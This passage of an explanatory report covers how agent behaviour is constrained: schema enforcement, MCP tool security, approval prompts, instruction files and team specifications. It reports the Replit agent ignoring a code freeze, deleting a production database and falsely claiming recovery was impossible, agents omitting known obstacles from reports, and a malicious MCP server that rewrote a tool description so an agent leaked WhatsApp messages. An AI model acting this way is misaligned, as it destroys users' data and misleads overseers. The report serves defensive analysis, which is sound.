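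The coverage figures date from January 2025, and the engines have changed since. SGLang, a program for running models on servers, now includes both XGrammar and Outlines, and its rival vLLM includes XGrammar. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for agents that can switch grammars mid-output, such as when the model stops writing prose and begins a tool call. It compiles schemas more than six times faster than earlier engines and adds almost nothing to the total running time. Coverage by hosted services may still be patchy. The company behind Outlines, .txt, titled a February 2026 post "Your schema already has the logic. Your inference provider just ignores it", though it has an interest in the comparison.

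No engine that enforces a schema can guarantee that the values in the JSON are right. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asks for orders from May of the previous year that arrived late, and the schema restricts the model to a list of real column names. A query that compared the expected delivery date with the shipping date, instead of the actual delivery date, would fit the schema but return the wrong orders.

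### Whether formats harm reasoning

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether requiring a format makes a model's answers worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu et al., 2024) tested five models on reasoning problems, with answers either in ordinary text or in a format such as JSON. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in text and 49% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. Llama 3 8B fell from 75% to 49%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%. JSON improved scores on some classification tasks, where the model only had to choose from a list.

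Those scores come from instructions in the prompt, without any masking. One of the worst results in the paper occurred because GPT-3.5 Turbo, in an older "JSON mode" that did not enforce a schema, always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field on one task. A model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it. In the team's later test with Structured Outputs, GPT-4o mini lost 2.9 points on the maths problems and 1.1 on a second task, and gained 3.0 on a third.

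Kurt replied for .txt in *Say What You Mean* (November 2024). He found that one of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming any fields. He also rescored some of the team's recorded text answers, which were 35% correct under a strict pattern match, 57% when another model extracted the answer, as the team had done, and 61% under a more flexible pattern. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored one to four points higher with constrained decoding than without it on all three reasoning tasks. Kurt's company makes Outlines, but his criticisms of the prompts are easy to check and seem right.

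In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effects of the prompt and the mask separately. Across six open models on maths, science and logic questions, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format with a mask lowered it by a further 1.6. For JSON, the mask raised the share of valid outputs from 65.0% to 96.2% but lowered accuracy from 56.4% to 54.3%. Three recent commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. However, one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on maths when a mask enforced XML, another data format. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged.

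In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues found that, with the same prompt and format, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained output across eleven open models. Much of their disagreement with Lee and colleagues comes from scoring, because Lee and colleagues gave credit for a right answer in a broken format and Nguyen and colleagues counted it as wrong. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on school maths without constrained decoding and 87% with it, because only 0.2% of its unconstrained outputs met the format exactly. The stricter score is the relevant one for a developer whose program crashes on malformed JSON, but it is misleading as a measure of whether the model reasons worse.

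Their largest consistent gains, up to 17.4 points, came from rules about the answer itself. In one task the model had to join the last letters of four names. It listed a, a, d and y correctly but then wrote "aaday". With a rule requiring exactly four letters, it wrote "aady". The same kind of rule produced the $50 refund, so such rules help most when the model has worked out the right answer but makes a mistake writing it down.

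Enforcing a grammar can lower or raise the same model's scores, depending on the task, the prompt and the engine. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) reports that enforcing one lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Geng and colleagues had earlier found that Llama 3.1 8B gained about three points on each of three reasoning tasks with Guidance. Developers therefore have to test the combination they will run. Those tests can also go wrong, as when cutting off Qwen's reasoning produced an early score of 27%.

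Larger schemas tend to reduce accuracy more. In Fan's tests on competition maths, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90% with one reasoning field and one answer field, and 55% with a long nested schema. Much of that drop came from truncated responses, and a higher token limit recovered most of it. GPT-4o mini fell from 62% in free text to 34% with the long schema, even though none of its responses hit the limit. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96% to 91% on a harder set, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

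Fan's most worrying result for agents came when the interface forced GPT-4o mini to reply with only a tool call. The model skipped its written reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

Letting the model reason in free text before it fills in the fields avoids most of these losses. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a version that added fewer than 15 tokens, in which the model reasons freely and the mask switches on only for the final answer. A refund agent built this way could compare the customer's story with the order record in free text, and the mask would then apply only to the order number and the amount.

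## Tool protocols: the Model Context Protocol

A valid tool call still has to reach a system that can carry it out. The shop's refund agent might use a payment service, an order database and a courier's tracking service, each from a different company. Without a common standard, engineers would have to write a separate connection between each agent and each service.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, standardises the messages between agents and services. In July 2026 the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Agents increasingly use MCP tools to change outside systems as well as to look things up. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 public tools, in which tools that make such changes grew from 27%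 to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

### One refund through the protocol

*Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers* (Park, 2026) describes MCP's three participants. The *host* is the application the user deals with, here the shop's support agent. A *server* is a program that offers tools, either on the same computer or over the internet. A *client* inside the host handles the connection to one server.

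The client first sends a request named `tools/list`, and the server replies with its tools. The entry for a refund tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund an order to the original payment card.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order": {"type": "integer"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "maximum": 50}
    },
    "required": ["order", "amount"]
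  },
  "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": true}
}
```

The host puts the tool's name, description and schema into the model's context. The model doesn't see the code behind the tool, so it has to judge from this text whether the tool fits the customer's request. If it chooses the tool, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the name and the arguments. *Tools* (2026), part of the official Model Context Protocol specification, requires the server to validate all inputs. This applies even if the host has already forced the model's output to fit the schema, because the server can't check whether the host did so.

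A remote server may also require an *access token*, a string that shows what an account holder has permitted. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the procedure. The client's first request carries no token, so the server rejects it and returns instructions for getting one. The client opens a browser page, where someone at the shop logs in and approves *scopes*, such as permission to issue refunds. A separate authorization server then issues the token, and the client attaches it to every later request.

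The MCP server must check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this server. Otherwise the operator of the courier's server could take a token it received from the shop and use it at the payment server. Tying tokens to one server depends on support from the authorization server (Model Context Protocol security guidance, 2026). If the token is valid but its scope is too narrow, the payment server should refuse the call and name the missing scope, and the client can then ask the account holder to grant it.

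The server runs the refund and returns text, structured data or both. If the tool has an output schema, the structured data must follow it. A failed call produces one of two kinds of error. A request for an unknown tool gets a protocol error, which a model can seldom fix. A wrong date format or an amount out of range gets an error message inside the ordinary result, and the client should pass that message to the model so that it can correct the call. Either way, text from the server enters the model's context and may contain a prompt injection.

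### The revision of July 2026

Before 28 July 2026, a client and server opened their connection with a handshake, and a remote server could then issue a session identifier for the client to repeat in each request. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that this tied a client to the one machine that stored its session, which made it hard to spread traffic over many machines. The protocol then removed both the handshake and the sessions (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it.

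The change was mainly for reliability and scale, but it also affects security. The security company Akamai credits it with eliminating protocol-session hijacking, but warns that the new ways of keeping state give attackers new openings. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now returns a *handle* like `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model copies into later calls. A model that handles two baskets can copy the wrong handle.

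The specification describes a handle as "a name, not a capability" and recommends that a server with logins check the caller's rights to it on every call. If the shop's server skipped that check, anyone who obtained another customer's handle could change that customer's basket. According to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, the revision moves critical security duties from the protocol to developers and operators.

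Authorisation became stricter. If an authorisation server's reply includes the server's name, the client must check it against the name recorded at the start, which prevents the client from completing a login with the wrong server. The specification recommends including the name but does not require it, so clients cannot always make this check. Clients also must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server at another. Authorisation as a whole remains optional, and MCP servers on the user's own computer take their credentials from local settings.

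The revision also lets tool schemas use every keyword in JSON Schema 2020-12, which was already the default version (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A refund tool's schema could, for example, require either an order number or a receipt number. Developers can therefore write more of their rules in a form that code can check, provided that the other side's validator supports the keywords.

The revision deprecates three older features, which will keep working for at least twelve months. *Logging* sent a server's log messages through the protocol. *Sampling* let a server ask the host's model to generate text, which Park says left it unclear who was responsible for user approval and for defending against prompt injection. *Roots* let a client tell a server which folders it could use, but nothing in the protocol stopped the server from opening others, so Roots was only a soft constraint for developers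 who relied on it for security. Developers can instead set the permitted folders in the server's own configuration or confine the server in a sandbox.

MCP requests sent over the internet now include the tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway can enforce a hard constraint by blocking a tool by name, without reading the rest of the message.

### What code can check

| Question about a tool call | What settles it |
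|---|---|
| Does the message have the required form? | Client and server code |
| Do the arguments fit the schema? | Server code |
| Is the token meant for this server? | Server code |
| Does the token's scope cover the action? | Server code |
| Is this the right tool for the request? | The model's judgement |
| Do the arguments suit the task? | The model's judgement |
| Does the tool do what its description says? | Trust in the server's developer |
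| Is a "read-only" tool really read-only? | Trust in the server's developer |

Even the first four are certain only if developers implement the checks correctly. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), issued two months before the revision, quotes the protocol's documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." The agency found that many implementations had no authentication. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026), a study of faults in MCP servers, notes that a server may also advertise a schema that doesn't match the function behind it. For example, the refund tool's schema might set a maximum of 50 while the function accepts any amount.

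A correct scope check also protects little if the scope is broad. The NSA describes how users of the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, gave the server's tools blanket access to private and public repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could then use a valid token to copy private material into a public repository. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a safer arrangement at GitHub, which runs its MCP server read-only for automated workflows and sends changes through a separate job with its own permissions.

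The labels in the last row of the table are called *annotations*. A server can use them to state whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. If a server states nothing, clients should assume the riskier answer for all four. A client might skip its confirmation prompt for a read-only tool and show a warning for a destructive one (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

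A dishonest server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. During the original design review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label that it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the protocol calls every label a hint and requires clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers. According to the post, most clients trust a server once the user has chosen to install it. The post recommends network controls or sandboxing when guarantees are needed.

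### A malicious server beside a WhatsApp server

The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected a client to a trusted MCP server for WhatsApp and to a second, malicious server. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and later replaced it. The new description led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval.

The WhatsApp server received requests from a client that had permission to make them, so the attack needed no malformed message or stolen token and would have passed checks on form, audience and scope. A client could store the description that the user approved and ask for approval again if it changes, but the NSA found that servers could often change their capabilities without a new approval. Comparing descriptions would also miss one that was misleading from the start.

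The danger came from the combination of servers. The annotations post cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak data even if each tool works as described, and MCP makes it easy to combine them from several servers. A host can prevent a session from having all three, or track where data came from, as the CaMeL system does.

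### Wrong tools and missing calls

A model may choose tools badly even when the servers are trustworthy. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. The tools returned simulated results, which in about a third of the scenarios contained a problem, such as missing data or a prompt injection. An agent passed only if it made the expected tool calls and gave a correct answer. The best combination of model and software, Claude Opus 4.5 on the Vectara platform, scored 74.8%.

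The table shows how the failures of four of the models divided by type when they ran on LlamaIndex, another agent framework:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 73.7% | 70.8% | 66.1% | 64.2% |
| Left out a required call | 46% | 57% | 55% | 39% |
| Repeated an unsuitable call | 22% | 21% | 22% | 30% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 15% | 13% | 13% | 24% |
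| Wrong or missing arguments | 15% | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong order | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

A schema check could have caught only some of the failures in the row for arguments. The most common failure was leaving out a call, such as one to check a calendar for conflicts before creating an event. A schema check can't detect this because it validates only the messages that are sent.

Naik and colleagues' figures poorly fit their conclusion that stronger models tend to leave out tool calls while weaker ones choose or repeat the wrong ones. GPT-OSS-120B, which was among the weakest models, left out calls about as often as GPT-5.2 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.5, which scored highest, left them out less often than either.

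Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 78.2% with one available tool to 62.3% with seven. It also fell from 82.3% in scenarios with one round of calls to 51.2% in scenarios with seven rounds. If each round succeeded independently 82.3% of the time, only 26% of seven-round scenarios would succeed. The actual drop is smaller, plausibly because some of the one-round failures come from the final answer, which the agent writes only once.

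The team also tested three guardrails that examined each proposed tool call before it ran. One checked the arguments, one looked for required calls the agent had skipped, and one looked for irrelevant or redundant calls. If a guardrail objected, the agent received feedback and could retry twice before the program blocked the call and alerted a human. Each guardrail was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its verdicts were probabilistic, although the paper calls the guardrails "rule-based".

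With Claude Opus 4.5, the guardrails fixed 30 of 151 failed scenarios and caused 2 of the 429 successful ones to fail, raising the success rate from 74% to 79%. Safety instructions in the prompt added only 0.4 points for the same model. The guardrails' gain may be somewhat overstated, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the scenarios and graded the runs, and may have had the same blind spots in all three jobs. Its grades matched human ones in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, and the models they tested now have successors.

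### Whether people read approval prompts

The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, and that clients show the user the arguments before sending them. If the host's code waits for a person to approve each call and the agent has no other way to reach the tool, no call can run without approval. The protection then depends on whether that person notices when a call is wrong.

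The most detailed evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask for permission before it runs commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

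For an experiment described in the later report, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

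The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, since the stakes were the same throughout.

Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

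A refund prompt can have the same defect. If it shows only an order number and $40, a manager can't tell that the order belongs to another customer. Showing the customer's name, the item and the complaint beside the order record would let the manager check whether they match. Sending only refunds above $50 for approval would reduce the number of prompts.

People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, although some of those rejections are probably about taste, not safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task rather than once at the end.

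Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check by default. A language model reviews riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program goes back to prompting the user. The check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped its instructions, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

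In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

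## Written instructions: the Replit database deletion

Claude Code's approval prompts are part of the program, so the model has to wait until the user answers. A user can also tell the model in conversation to ask for approval, but this is a soft constraint because the model can fail to follow it. Jason Lemkin gave such an instruction in July 2025 while building an app on Replit, a platform whose coding agent writes and runs software from descriptions in ordinary language. The agent still deleted his production database, which held the app's live data.

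### The code freeze

Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting software businesses. He was "vibe coding", or describing a program in conversation and letting an AI write it. On 18 July he complained on X that Replit was "constantly ignoring code freezes", periods when nobody may change the software, and had now deleted the database. The lost records covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*.

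Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's article, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SFist (2025) quotes another instruction, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

The agent could reach the live data because Replit apps used a single database for both development and customers, as HackerNoon explains. The agent needed to change that database to do its ordinary work, so any command that could delete test data could also delete customer records.

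Lemkin then asked the agent what had happened. His screenshots show it calling the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and saying that it had "panicked". The same model generated these messages after the deletion, so they are poor evidence of what caused it. Lemkin also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data to hide the damage.

The agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, which was false. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that returns an app and its database to an earlier checkpoint. SaaStr later wrote that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback. If so, it was answering without evidence, like a chatbot that answers legal questions from memory. HackerNoon credits Replit with restoring the database, while The Weekly Swarm reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself.

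Many of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. He wrote that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

### Two databases instead of one

Masad announced changes within 72 hours, according to SaaStr. Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases. This feature was still in beta when Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described it. Masad also promised better rollback and a planning and chat mode, in which users could discuss an app without risking its code.

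An app on Replit finds its database through a setting called `DATABASE_URL`. This setting now points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published app. For most apps, the agent can still view production data through a read-only copy, according to Replit's documentation.

The freeze protected the data only as long as the model followed it. With separate development and production databases, a delete command sent to the agent's usual database address empties the development database, whether or not the model follows the freeze. This separation is a hard constraint as long as the agent has no other way to change production data. If a developer leaves the production password in a file that the agent can read, the agent may still be able to connect to the production database.

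Some risk remains even without such a leak. The agent writes the code that runs against live data once the user publishes the app, so a faulty clean-up routine could still delete customer records. Read access also lets private records enter the model's context, and another tool might then send them elsewhere. Rollback limits the damage from a deletion, but it discards everything added since the checkpoint.

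The planning mode could be a restriction enforced by the program or only a written instruction. If the program takes away the tools for editing files and changing data, the model can't use them. If it only adds a line to the context asking the model to plan and not act, the model can still make changes, as it did during the code freeze.

Newer models seem to respect limits better. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged about half as often for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Halving the rate makes a written freeze more useful, but a company with one production database may not survive the remaining failures.

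### Instructions that drop out of the context

A model can also break an instruction because the instruction is no longer in its input. Each model has a *context window*, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. When a long session approaches this limit, many agents use *compaction*, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. Suppose a user tells an agent on Monday not to touch the database before Friday. If Tuesday's summary describes the new login page but omits this instruction, the model no longer receives it and may change the database too early.

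OpenAI introduced an experimental alternative in Codex with GPT-6 Astra. According to InfoQ (2026), the agent keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search earlier windows. This preserves the original wording of the freeze, but the model still has to note the freeze or search for it before running a command, and it may do neither.

Developers can put lasting instructions in a file instead of relying on the conversation. The surrounding program can then load the file at the start of every session.

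### Instruction files and written specifications

The most common such file is AGENTS.md, a plain text file kept in a project's *repository*, the folder that holds its code and history. Claude Code uses the name CLAUDE.md. More than 60,000 public repositories have one, according to a count cited by Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. A typical file describes the layout of the project, gives the commands for building and testing it, and sets out style rules. A shop's file might include these lines:

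```text
Run the payment tests before proposing a change.
Store all amounts in cents.
Never edit the refund limit without approval.
```

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that agents differ in which files they load and when. Gemini CLI merges instructions from three levels, including a global file and a project file. Hermes looks for several file names in a fixed order and uses the first it finds. If a repository contains both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, Hermes loads only AGENTS.md, so a rule that appears only in CLAUDE.md never reaches the model.

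Mistral Vibe and OpenCode load a subfolder's instruction file only when the agent uses its reading tool on a file there. This saves context space, but if the agent deletes the whole subfolder without first reading a file in it, the model may not have received the subfolder's rules. Hermes scans instruction files for prompt injections and blocks the entire file if it finds a match, so a false alarm would remove every rule in the file, including the safety rules.

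*Specification-driven development* goes further and puts most of the planning in writing before any code exists. The developer and the agent first agree on requirements, then a design, and then a list of tasks, which the agent carries out. For the shop's refund tool, the requirement might be that refunds above $50 need a manager's approval. The design would specify which program checks the approval and where the record is kept. One task would be to write a test with a refund of $50.01.

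The main advantage is that a person can correct a misunderstanding before the agent turns it into code. For example, if the design stores the approval in a field that the model fills in, a reviewer can catch the mistake before the agent has written hundreds of lines of code that depend on it. The documents are still soft constraints, since the agent can write code that departs from them. The test is a hard constraint if the repository rejects any change that fails it and the agent can't edit the test.

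### Whether instruction files improve results

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, and built a second set of 138 tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent attempted the tasks without an instruction file and with a model-generated one. On the second set, each agent also attempted the tasks with the developers' own file. A task counted as solved if the finished code passed all the tests.

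Model-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and by 2 points on the new tasks, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could be due to chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files raised the average cost by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks, and developers' files also raised costs. GPT-5.2 cost $0.38 per task without a file and $0.54 with the developers' file.

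The agents often followed the instructions. They used a Python tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the extra cost. But overviews of the repository did not help them find the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the instruction files to requirements that an agent can't find elsewhere in the repository, such as unusual conventions.

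This is good evidence that instruction files change what agents do, but weak evidence that agents would obey a code freeze. Using a recommended tool helps an agent finish its task, whereas a freeze forbids changes that may look like progress. The average of 1.6 uses per task doesn't show how many runs ignored the instruction. The success rate may understate the benefit of these files, because a file may improve style or security in ways the tests don't measure.

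*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared ways of delivering the instructions. Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) attempted 15 tasks, and Codex (GPT-5.5) attempted the same 15 plus two more. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times under each condition. In one condition, the program put the full AGENTS.md into the context, and in another, the agent could look up topics in a set of reference files.

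| Instructions | Claude Code: solved | Codex: solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md in the context | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference files on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculates that it would have detected a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time. For two of the three repositories, the reference files also contained 10 to 18 times as many words as AGENTS.md, so the comparison in the last row varies the content as well as the method of delivery.

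Khatri examined the near misses. In one, the agent built an entire compiler optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, it waited for a login token to fail before renewing it, although the task required renewing it in advance. He concludes that the agents lacked programming skill, not facts about the project. Adding the real AGENTS.md turned none of the near misses into a success.

One instruction did seem to save time. The file for a compiler project called opshin warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and its average time fell from 2,689 seconds to 2,066. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri found it after the fact. It still fits the other study, because the warning changed how the agent worked but didn't make its code correct more often.

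### When the instructions multiply

A longer file has more rules that the model can break, and small failure rates compound across rules as they do across the steps of a long task. If a model followed each of 50 rules 98% of the time, independently, it would follow all 50 in only 36% of runs.

Khatri cites earlier research in which models used long prompts unevenly and often neglected material in the middle. A safety rule halfway down a long file could therefore have less effect than the same rule at the top. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant relation between the length of an instruction file and the success rate. However, the developer-written files in their study ranged from 24 to 2,003 words, and even the longest would fill only a small part of a modern context window. They also measured how many tasks the agents solved, not the share of rules they obeyed, so their result doesn't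 show how well agents follow a rule after hours of tool results.

The extra instructions seemed to make the tasks harder. With instruction files written by developers, GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens, the text a model generates before acting. GPT-5.1 mini used some of its steps searching for and rereading instruction files that were already in its context.

Long files are also hard for people to maintain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to measure the effect of these files and maintain them like configuration. It describes a README in its author's own collection of agent skills that gave three inconsistent counts. If two rules are similarly inconsistent, the developer may not know which one the agent will follow.

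### A safety document for a team of agents

The strongest evidence for written specifications comes from teams of agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The researchers chose these targets so that no program could meet both. Treating 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each already costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

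Researchers compared a single agent with a team in which one manager divided the work among eight programmers. The team's programs usually caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about one point with Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers then changed the team's instructions. In one version, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the task and shared it with every programmer. In another, the manager named one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged across the models using a regression. The last column gives an estimate of how much of that gain came from agents testing the whole program, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

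| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 points (not significant) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Document and lead | 31.8 points | 62% |

The document helped some models more than others. It hardly changed how often the agents tested the complete program. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each programmer more cautious within its own part. Caution can be expensive here, since a program that treated every patient would catch every case but cost $4,000 per patient.

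Naming a safety lead worked by making one agent responsible for safety. In the ordinary team, agents were less likely to test the whole program, and those that noticed a problem were less likely to fix it. Telling all eight programmers that each was responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, but naming one of them as safety lead often did. Both instructions are soft constraints, so the difference came from what they asked for and whom they addressed.

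A second task, to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, gave similar results. The safety document and the lead together brought teams within a few points of the single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. The study covers only Claude models. An agent wrote each safety document, and a careful human might have written better ones.

Added instructions can also make an agent's reports more honest. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the term "blocker deception" for an agent's failure to report an obstacle that stopped its work, such as a missing file. According to the system card's summary, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it added instructions in Codex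 that substantially reduce these omissions. Accurate reports would have helped Lemkin, although they would have reached him after the deletion.

### Obeying an incomplete specification

If the code freeze had been Lemkin's only instruction, an agent could have followed it literally and still deleted his data, because emptying a database does not require changing any code. His instruction to show all proposed changes did cover the deletion. People working on the project would probably have understood that the freeze protected the data too, but a model has to infer this from the wording and the context.

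Most requests leave some decisions open. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by the security company Trail of Bits, notes that "Add error handling to this function" could mean checking the inputs, catching errors or recording them in a log, and a model may choose differently each time. The company also tried a request that seems to leave nothing open. It asked three leading models to translate a short C function that adds one to a whole number into Python.

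All three returned the obvious translation, but it does not always behave like the original. C's ordinary whole numbers have a maximum, often 2,147,483,647, and the language does not define what happens when a program adds one to it. Python produces the next number. The original programmer may have known that the input would never get that high, or may have relied on how one compiler handled it. The C code doesn't show which, so the models had to choose, and none of their answers mentioned the difference.

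The sepsis task's two requirements contradicted each other, so each agent had to decide how to weigh missed cases against money. The shop's rule leaves a smaller decision open. "Refund damaged items up to $50" doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each item or to the whole order, so an agent could follow the rule exactly and refund $100 for two broken kettles. The shop can add "per order" and enforce the total in code. A formal specification, written in a language with exact rules of meaning, would force the shop to choose a limit, but it wouldn't help the shop decide which one it wants.

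A request can also rest on a wrong diagnosis. A user of Vendetect, a Trail of Bits tool that detects copied code, asked Claude for help with a crash. Claude blamed a complicated function and rewrote it. The rewrite stopped the crash but broke the function, so the tool no longer produced results. Two files in the user's repository had caused the crash, because their names differed only in capitalisation and his Mac treated them as the same name.

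Claude's explanation seemed plausible even to the engineer who had written the function. He found the fault when he saw the empty output and ran the project's existing tests, which failed. A repository rule that blocks changes with failing tests would have stopped this one without anyone having to judge the explanation.

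## Scripted workflows: Salesforce's Agent Script

Many business tasks need their steps done in a certain order. The shop, for example, has to check who a customer is before its agent reveals details of a purchase. If this check appears only in the agent's instructions, the model may skip it. In a *workflow*, code fixes the order of the steps, so the program looks up the purchase only after the check has succeeded.

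Salesforce sells software for managing customers and sales. The agents in its product Agentforce originally chose every step themselves. Since February 2026, developers have been able to write Agentforce agents in Agent Script, a language that mixes ordinary program logic with prompts for the model.

### Between a workflow and a free-running agent

A common design for free-running agents is ReAct, in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again. The model chooses each step after seeing the last result, so it can respond to surprises, but nobody knows in advance which path it will take. In a fixed workflow, code chooses every step and calls the model only for jobs such as summarising a complaint.

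Several designs lie in between. The model can choose the next step from a list that code keeps up to date, so that, for example, a refund tool appears only after the customer has logged in. The model can also write a complete plan at the start, which code then carries out. A fixed workflow can also include one step in which the model investigates freely with read-only tools. Olfa Kharrat, a product director at Salesforce, describes six levels of control, from agents without instructions to agents with scripts.

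### Why Salesforce added fixed logic

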